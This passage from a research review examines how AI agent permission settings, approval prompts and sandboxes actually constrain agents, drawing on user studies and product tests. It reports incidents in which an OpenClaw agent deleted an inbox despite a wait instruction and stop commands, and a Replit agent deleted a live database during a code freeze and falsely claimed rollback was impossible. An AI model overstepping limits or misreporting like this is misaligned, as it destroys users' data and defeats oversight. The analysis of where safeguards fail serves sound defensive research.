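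*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) compared broad and narrow permissions by giving 16 participants two kinds of prompt. One offered standing permission only for a whole tool, such as sending any email to anyone. The other offered standing permissions with limits, such as searching within one folder. Participants granted a standing permission in 13.3% of decisions with the first kind and 46.3% with the second.

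That study was small and tested a tool its authors had built, and 13 of its 16 participants said they normally clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Still, it suggests that participants in Yan's study chose some of their "ask" rules because the four categories were broad. But narrow rules wouldn't necessarily have stopped more overreach, because an action that exceeds a narrow permission triggers another prompt, and Yan's rule group let most overreach through by approving prompts.

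### Did people mind the overreach?

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, whether or not the user liked it. Some overreach was evidently welcome. Of the 109 people who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight, 98 approved, and few people would call that a failure of oversight. The main result holds without this action, with the approval group blocking 68% of overreach, the escalation group 60% and the rule group 45%.

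Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how twenty computer science students felt about unrequested actions by OpenClaw, a real agent they used for five everyday tasks. The students regretted it when the agent did more than they would have authorized, even when they rated the result a success. They trusted it least, at 3.10 out of 5, when it drafted and sent an email to a professor, and they wanted approval prompts most for that task. They worried less about a higher-stakes task, checking which version of an assignment to submit, apparently because they could verify the answer.

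Yan's participants had similar priorities, since all three groups approved the public post least often. But the students regretted actions the agent took without showing them first, whereas most of Yan's participants saw the lounge pass and its price before approving it. Some probably approved it just because they liked the idea. The 24 approvals that contradicted an earlier "never" are better evidence of unwanted actions, although these people may also have changed their minds once they saw a concrete offer.

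Others may have approved because they assumed the assistant had a good reason to ask. Wu, Yang and colleagues' participants shared a piece of data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a task required it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary. A prompt stating that the user hadn't asked for the action might therefore help. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

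At the end of the session, participants reviewed every action that had run and marked it as fine, not what they wanted, or uncertain. Those answers would measure harm better than the task labels do, though someone who has just approved a purchase may be reluctant to call it a mistake.

### Felt control and actual protection

Participants also rated how much they felt in control on a scale from 1 to 7. Yan reports that these ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably between the rule group and either of the others. The same was true of effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the design with a real assistant. Yet one and a half times as much overreach went through in the rule group as in the approval group, so the control ratings did not indicate which design protected participants better.

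This does not establish an illusion of control, because participants in the rule group did decide what the assistant could do. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, and their own rules allowed the other 15.

The rule group blocked an average of 2.8 of the seven overreach actions. They may have been wrong about how well they had protected themselves, but Yan did not ask them how many actions they thought they had blocked. If they had guessed five, that would have been good evidence of an illusion.

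The ratings are also some evidence against the idea that writing rules gives people a special feeling of control, since the rule group should then have felt more in control than people who only answered prompts. But every group could refuse actions, and none had a rule menu that secretly did nothing, like the dummy controls in some psychological experiments, so the study can't show how much of the feeling came from having any say at all. The study could also have missed a real difference, because with about 35 people in each of two groups, it had only about an even chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation.

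### How well the result holds up

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rule group alone because it was smaller. Nineteen of the rule group's 35 members joined in this second round and could have differed from the earlier participants, but they don't seem to have caused the result. Among the 94 people in the initial randomized sample, the rule group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the escalation group (4.4 to 33.5).

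The randomized groups also differed in size, with 34 people in the approval group, 44 in the escalation group and only 16 in the rule group. If each person had an equal chance of joining each group, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. Yan analyzed only completed sessions, so the rule group may be small because more people gave up when they had to write rules. If those who finished were unusually agreeable, they might also have approved more of what the assistant proposed.

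The rule group's difference from the escalation group is less certain than its difference from the approval group. Running more tests raises the chance of a fluke, so Yan corrected the results for six tests. The gap between the rule and approval groups remained significant (p = 0.009), but the 14.5-point gap between the rule and escalation groups did not (p = 0.068).

The three designs also differed in things like when people made decisions and which actions they saw, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made every group more willing to approve actions.

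The most important limitation for calibrated delegation is that the assistant was equally unreliable for everyone, so Yan's results can't show whether people would write different rules for a more reliable one. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the request, and participants wrote their rules before seeing it act. "Ask" is a sensible rule for an unfamiliar assistant, and it would have been a good one for this assistant if people had refused more of the actions that went too far.

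In the simulation, a "never" rule always worked, because Yan had assigned every action to a category beforehand. Yan also built a working version in which a model sorts real tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a test on 120 tools, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

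## Whether a setting actually restrains the agent

Users can choose a sensible level of autonomy only if they know how each setting affects the agent. Commercial agents, like Yan's working version, don't always apply a rule the way its user expects. A rule such as "ask me before deleting anything" can stop every deletion or none, depending on how the software applies it.

### Three ways to apply the same rule

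A user who wants an agent never to publish code without approval can say so in the chat or in a file of standing instructions. The model usually follows such instructions, but nothing stops the agent if it doesn't. Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of the model's output, Anthropic recommends a hook, which runs the user's own check before the agent acts.

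A second model can also check each action, as in auto mode. The agent can't skip this check, because ordinary code sends the action to the second model. But in Anthropic's test, the second model allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Ordinary code can also apply the rule without calling a model. A deny rule blocks any requested action that matches a pattern, while a sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and websites a command can reach. These limits work the same way however long the session has run. But they can't account for what the user wants, so a rule against publishing blocks a typo correction as well as an unfinished product.

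A requirement that an agent ask permission can be enforced by code or only given to the model as an instruction. In Claude Code's Manual mode, code pauses the agent until the user answers. If the user has only told the agent to ask first, the model decides whether to ask. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the agent asks about, multiplied by the share of those that the user refuses. A user who refuses 90% of harmful requests catches 90% of harmful actions if code forces the agent to ask every time, but only 72% if the agent asks about 80% of them. The user may not notice the difference, because no prompt appears when the agent fails to ask.

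### What five products enforced in mid-2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner divide permission systems into three steps. First, the user specifies a policy, for instance by choosing "always", "once" or "never", or by describing it in ordinary language. The system then derives an internal policy, which may be exactly what the user chose or a model's interpretation of it. Finally, the system enforces the internal policy when the agent tries to act. Perfect enforcement helps little if the internal policy is wrong. If a user allows an agent to share their passport details only with airlines, and a model turns this into a list that includes a travel agency, the system will let the agent share the details with that agency.

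The review covers 21 systems, mostly research proposals. Twelve enforced policies through ordinary code or the user's own decisions, and one relied on the agent to comply. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Users who can't withdraw a permission can't adjust their delegation when the agent turns out to be unreliable.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products in late May and early June 2026. They gave each product access to a test Gmail account or a folder if it offered that option, asked it to do the same tasks under each available setting, and then tried to revoke the access.

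| Product | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Whether to grant access, such as deleting files in a folder | Users could not revoke access in the app, and old sessions kept it when reopened |
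| ChatGPT, chat mode | Whether to approve each action that needed permission | It always asked, and users could not approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission policy | It used Gmail through a remote browser without asking |
| Codex | User approval or automated review | Automated review was off by default, and turning it on affected every tool in the session |

Users may not be able to predict how the rest of a product behaves from a setting in one part of it. A ChatGPT user who had approved each Gmail action in chat mode might have expected the same prompts in agent mode, but agent mode didn't let them approve or refuse anything.

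A subtler problem arose when the Claude chatbot drafted an email without asking for approval, although the user had chosen a setting that seemed to require it. The browser's log marked the action as not needing approval. When the researchers asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that a model was sometimes reviewing actions in the user's place without telling the user. But the log doesn't show why the product skipped the approval, and a fixed exemption for drafts could have had the same effect. A draft is also fairly harmless until someone sends it. Still, on either explanation, the "Needs approval" setting didn't always require approval, and the only stricter option was to block the action completely.

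Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They argue that commercial agents give users an appearance of control while reducing their actual control. But they did not ask users what they believed, so the study can't show whether anyone had an illusion of control.

Some of these findings may be out of date. Since Anthropic's October announcement about auto mode, users of most Claude apps should expect a model to approve some actions. That does not settle whether selecting "Needs approval" always produces a prompt. In Codex, users still have to enable automated review themselves.

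### The deleted inbox

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said an agent had deleted email from her inbox. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can control through chat apps. In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She believed it would wait for her confirmation.

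Only the model's compliance enforced this restriction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that Yue's instruction was an ordinary chat message. Her inbox was large enough to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation to make room, a process called compaction. According to Yue, this removed her instruction. Anthropic's documentation warns of the same risk in Claude Code.

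The agent began deleting every email older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Over three minutes, Yue sent it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

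Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same approach had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox". She had done much of what calibrated delegation requires by testing the agent where errors would do little harm and giving it more access once it seemed reliable. But the toy inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there were no evidence that the agent would avoid this failure. When the agent lost the instruction, the whole inbox also lost its protection at once. An agent that fails to ask about one email in five, at random, is much easier to catch early than one that asks reliably for weeks and then stops.

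Compaction may not fully explain the incident. Yue had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed some. Outlets including Fortune (2026) and Krebs on Security (2026) covered the incident, but relied on her posts and screenshots.

When Yue confronted the agent, it apologized and said it had saved a "hard rule" requiring explicit approval before it acts. Tom's Hardware notes that text in the agent's memory file survives compaction, so this rule should last longer than a chat message, but it is still an instruction that code does not enforce.

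OpenClaw's developers changed the code that recognizes requests to stop. A plain "stop" already worked, according to Tom's Hardware, but Yue had used other wording. According to release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published just after the incident, version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the three commands she had tried. The notes don't mention Yue, but the match is probably not a coincidence. The change made it easier to halt an agent but did not make the agent ask before acting.

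OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as of June 2026, describes five modes for commands on the user's computer, from refusing them all to running them all. In "ask" mode, code holds any command that is not on the user's list of allowed commands until someone approves it, and by default refuses it if nobody is reachable. How much this mode restrains the agent depends on what the user has allowed. If one program both searches and deletes email, allowing the whole program lets deletions run without a prompt, so the user would have to limit that permission to searches.

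By May, OpenClaw agents with a single trusted user ran commands without prompts by default, which OpenClaw called "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw still described this as the default in September. If a user keeps that default and types "confirm before acting", the agent has an instruction to ask first but is still able to run commands without approval.

### The code freeze at Replit

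Something similar had happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI, and had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which he believed ruled out any change to the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

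The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company was working on a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss their project without risking their code. This suggests that Replit had no such enforced mode. The agent could also reach the production database, which held the live data, during development work. Masad wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

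Within days, Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system, which restores earlier versions of a project. According to NDTV, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that he also intended to enforce code freezes in future.

Separating the databases is the most reliable of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores a freeze. An agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the live one. In terms of the rule for prompts, separation reduces the harm from errors without requiring the agent to make fewer of them. Better rollback also reduces that harm, provided users know that it works.

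The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later found that it worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. The agent also said it had "panicked" and had knowingly broken his instructions. News reports repeated this as an admission, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its behavior. Since the agent was wrong about the rollback, its account of its motives deserves little weight. The same goes for the Claude chatbot's explanation of the email draft. Users therefore can't rely on an agent to tell them what its restrictions are or whether they can undo its mistakes.

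Both incidents became news because the agents did so much damage. Agents that wait for approval as told don't make the news, so we can't use these incidents to estimate how often agents disobey instructions. But the incidents do show that experienced people, including a specialist in AI alignment, can mistake an instruction for a limit on what the agent can do.

### Limits that code enforces

Many limits do work as users expect. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* notes that the agents Claude Code, Codex and Goose all use code to control approvals. In OpenClaw's read-only mode, the agent doesn't have the tools for editing files, and code blocks its attempts to run commands. Compaction can't remove these limits because they don't depend on the conversation. OpenClaw also ties each approval to the exact command, folder and files involved, and won't run the command if any of these change after the user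 approves it.

However, code enforces only what a rule covers, and users may think the rule covers more. OpenClaw's tool rules match tools by name, so forbidding the file-writing tool doesn't stop the agent from changing files by running a command. According to the documentation, the sandbox is meant to prevent that.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox for Claude Code's commands. The operating system lets a command change files only in the current folder, and a separate program lets it connect only to approved websites. Both limits also apply to any other program that the command starts. The user gets a prompt only when a command needs access beyond these limits.

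In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Users have to set up the sandbox first. On Linux and on WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, Anthropic requires two extra software packages. Users may also need to decide which folders and websites a project needs. If setup takes two hours and the sandbox removes 84 of 100 prompts a day, someone who spends thirty seconds on each prompt saves 42 minutes a day and recovers the setup time in about three days. Someone who approves by reflex in three seconds saves only about four minutes a day and needs about a month. So a sandbox saves the least time for the people who most need one because they don't read what they approve.

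A sandbox may also cover less of the agent than the user assumes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other services run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. Even then, the agent can leak any data it can read if it has internet access, and can damage any project it can edit.

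Not every sandbox would have prevented the two incidents. Yue wanted the agent to work on her email, so a sandbox would have had to let it reach her mail account, where it could still have deleted messages. She would have needed an enforced prompt for deletions or read-only access for the agent. Replit addressed the actual danger by separating the databases, which put the live data out of the agent's reach.

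Users can check some limits much as Michael and Roesner did, by using a test account and asking the agent to do something harmless that the setting should prevent. If the agent does it, the setting is weaker than it looks. If the agent declines, the user still needs to find out whether code blocked the action or the model complied with the setting. This is true even if the agent passes such tests for weeks, as Yue's did.

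## Agents that learn when to ask

Most autonomy settings change only when the user changes them. Some researchers are building agents that learn from experience when to ask, a form of adaptive automation. Users would no longer have to find the right setting, but delegation will be calibrated only if the agent learns from the right evidence. A record of approvals shows what the user allowed, but the user may have approved mistakes.

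### How Hedwig learns

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions how often to ask. It starts with its designers' assumptions about which changes are risky. When the agent proposes an action, such as editing a file, Hedwig first checks it against hard constraints enforced in code. For example, a developer might forbid changes to the folder that holds the live system's configuration.

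If the constraints don't determine how to handle an action, a small statistical model scores it on 13 features. These include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, the developer's earlier approvals and refusals of similar actions, past test failures, and the language model's self-reported confidence. In the paper's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary for later inspection, and those below 0.20 triggered a prompt to the developer.

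Hedwig adjusts the weights of its features after each decision by the developer. It stores these weights separately for each project, so they carry over to later sessions. Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about a file that other programs depend on after three refusals. Hedwig also saves the developer's corrections as short notes and gives the relevant ones to the language model in later tasks.

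Developers can list what Hedwig has learned and withdraw its trust in one area without erasing the rest. They can also add rules in plain language. Before saving a rule, Hedwig shows whether it will treat it as a hard constraint or as guidance for the model. This makes developers less likely to repeat Yue and Lemkin's mistake of treating an instruction as an enforced limit.

### What the evaluation tested

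Shukla and colleagues have so far tested Hedwig only on two invented developers, not on real users. The cautious one refused every change to public interfaces, data models and configuration, and the permissive one approved 19 of 20 requests. The researchers trained Hedwig on 20 decisions from each, repeated three times, and gave it two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total.

Hedwig asked for approval six times with the cautious developer's history and four times with the permissive one's. Another model judged that the cautious developer would have wanted to be asked about four of the changes and the permissive developer about none, so Hedwig asked all four necessary questions and six unnecessary ones. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's preferences in its instruction file, asked about only two of the four. It asked no unnecessary questions for either developer, though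 the researchers didn't count its ordinary permission prompts. They ran each condition only once, so a difference of two questions could easily be chance.

Even a perfect result would have shown only that Hedwig matched the developers' preferences, because the judge considered whether the developers would want to be asked, not whether a change was wrong. Hedwig runs the project's tests and takes past failures into account, but it learns how much those failures matter from the developer's decisions. If someone keeps approving changes after failed tests, Hedwig should gradually give failures less weight.

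It is also unclear whether the model learned the preferences correctly. The paper defines the weights so that raising a feature's weight makes automatic approval more likely. Yet in a separate exercise, the weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for a cautious developer who refused such changes and fell by 0.33 for a permissive one, both in the wrong direction under that definition. Overlap with other features, such as earlier refusals, might explain this, or the paper may have the sign reversed.

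### Learning from tired approvals

Salerno and colleagues warn that adaptive systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that as 400 people gained experience reviewing agent-written code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. An adaptive system that used only the approvals would treat them as evidence that these reviewers had come to trust the agents.

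Hedwig is exposed to this problem because it reduces its check-ins for anyone who has approved at least 90% of requests. Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code, 93% and later 97%. Both are above that threshold, so a typical user would qualify, and so would a very careful user whose agent rarely made mistakes.

An approval is much better evidence when it comes from an attentive user. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are wrong and the user approves all the correct ones. If the user catches 90% of the errors, only 1.1% of approved actions are wrong. If they catch 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, 8.8% are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10% without review. To weigh approvals properly, a system needs an estimate of the user's catch rate, which it could get by occasionally planting a harmless error and checking whether the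 user catches it. Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it discount careless approvals, but Shukla and colleagues didn't test this.

Learning from approvals given out of fatigue isn't always harmful. Prompts do little to protect someone who approves everything, so removing them saves time and adds little risk. But Hedwig doesn't replace the prompts with a better reviewer. Once it stops asking about a type of action, it also stops receiving the decisions that could correct it, unless the developer notices a problem and intervenes.

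Refusals can mislead a learning system too, because someone who refuses a command may object to only that command or to the whole approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limits they had meant to set.

### Where to place checks within a task

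*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) bases the timing of checks on the agent's accuracy instead of the user's approvals. The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a final result looked wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

In the researchers' scheduling model, each step has a probability of success, and one mistake spoils every later step. The model also includes the time needed to check a result, inspect each step and redo the work. It calculates backward from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

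In a simplified example, a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and checking the work halfway takes five seconds. If the first half contains a mistake, the check saves the 100 seconds it would take to redo the second half. An agent that gets 95% of steps right makes a mistake in the first half 23% of the time, so the check saves an average of 23 seconds and is worth making. At 99.5% accuracy, it saves an average of 2.5 seconds, which is less than the check takes, so checking only at the end is faster.

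Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people supervising a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks. Each person tried both the model's intermediate checkpoints and a single check at the end. Thirty-nine (81%) preferred the checkpoints and seven the single check. The checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced time by about 29% when the mistake came early but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

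Every task in this comparison contained a mistake. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have none, and extra checks would only slow those down. But participants spent an average of 32 seconds per task on confirmation, so the extra checks would probably still save time overall, though less than they did here.

This schedule does follow the agent's reliability, even where users would choose differently. Participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, but the agent often failed at it, so the model scheduled more. But the researchers set the agent's accuracy themselves in the experiment. They suggest that a real system could start from benchmark results and update its estimate after each success or failure. Such a system would count unnoticed errors as successes. If an agent gets 90% of steps right and the user notices half of its mistakes, the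 estimate will settle at 95%, and the system will schedule too few checks.

The model also minimizes time rather than harm. An agent can redo a bad image edit, but it can't take back an email or restore a permanently deleted file. Zhou and colleagues propose requiring checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy, but they have not tested this.

### Predicting data permissions

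Wu and colleagues asked people which data an assistant could share with which services, then built a system to predict their answers. It combines a language model with a method that finds people who answered similarly. The model is given the person's earlier decisions and the details of the new request. On 7,563 decisions by 181 people, the system was right 85.1% of the time. When it decided only the 25.9% of requests on which it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but users would have to answer the rest.

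People allowed 69% of the requests in this test, so a program that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, the system did slightly worse, at 66.9%. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, it was right 77.7% of the time.

The test included only answers of "always share" and "never share". It left out answers that applied to one occasion only, which made up more than half of participants' answers. The results therefore cover the cases where people had made up their minds, which may be easier to predict. Even so, the system would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said "never".

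The system predicts what users would choose, whether or not they choose well. In the study, 97% of participants shared at least some data that a task didn't need, and even a perfect predictor would repeat such mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain cases to users and letting them revoke permissions and give feedback. They measured how accurate the confident predictions were, but not whether people would notice and correct the wrong ones. Such corrections would matter, because saved answers on Android often failed to match what people wanted later.

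### Exceptions that never change

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes PegasusAI Studio, a system that helps scientists build workflows, which are sets of linked computing jobs, and run them on shared computers. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. But they always need approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. They also need approval to change anything elsewhere in the user's home folder, partly because an agent could otherwise edit the file that sets its own permissions.

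The exception depends on the stakes and ignores both the user's habits and the agent's record. Repeated approvals by a tired user can't remove it, though that user can still approve a bad submission. It also gives developers the firm limits they want in agents. But it stays in place even if the agent becomes very reliable. If one submission in 1,000 is bad, the user catches 90% of the bad ones, and each review costs $0.50, then by the earlier cost rule the prompt is worthwhile only if a bad submission costs more than about $560.

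Thareja and colleagues say they would relax such limits only with evidence that an agent can do the work reliably without human correction. Studio is designed to collect some of this evidence by recording, after a failed workflow, whether the user asked the agent for help and whether the next run succeeded. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. This is better evidence than a count of approvals because it includes outcomes, although a workflow can finish successfully and still produce a wrong scientific result. When the paper appeared in November 2026, the researchers had no user feedback to analyze, and workflow submission still required approval.

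### Showing users how reliable an agent is

A system could also leave the setting to users and show them how often the agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for research on whether measured reliability would calibrate people's trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence, which can be misleading. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people an agent's success rates and then recorded which autonomy setting they chose, but several have tested parts of the idea.

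In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants corrected an agent's behavior and later decided whether to delegate to it. The group that saw demonstrations chosen to highlight contrasts in the agent's behavior delegated the most. In that group, people who delegated had better agents than those who didn't. The other groups showed no such difference. This is the closest result to calibrated delegation, but participants saw examples of behavior rather than a success rate, and they made a single yes-or-no choice instead of setting a level of autonomy for each kind of action.

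People also restrict an agent more when they see it make mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' study, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once when the assistant requested only necessary data, compared with 79% when it also requested unnecessary data. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26%.

However, information about an agent can raise delegation without showing that the agent is reliable. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, to assess an AI system's answers about short videos. Participants then said whether they would reject its help on a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully. Half also saw an editable graph of the objects and actions behind each answer. They were more willing to delegate,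 although the graph did not guarantee a correct answer. The 13 people in groups that received deliberate errors were less willing to delegate. Willingness to delegate also rose from one task to the next, even after the researchers adjusted for trust. The groups were small and not fully random, and participants only said what they would do.

Accurate information may also have little effect on people who overrate their own ability. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own judgment.

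Researchers should therefore test a reliability display with both a good agent and a bad one. If the display leads people to give both agents more autonomy, it has not helped them calibrate their delegation.
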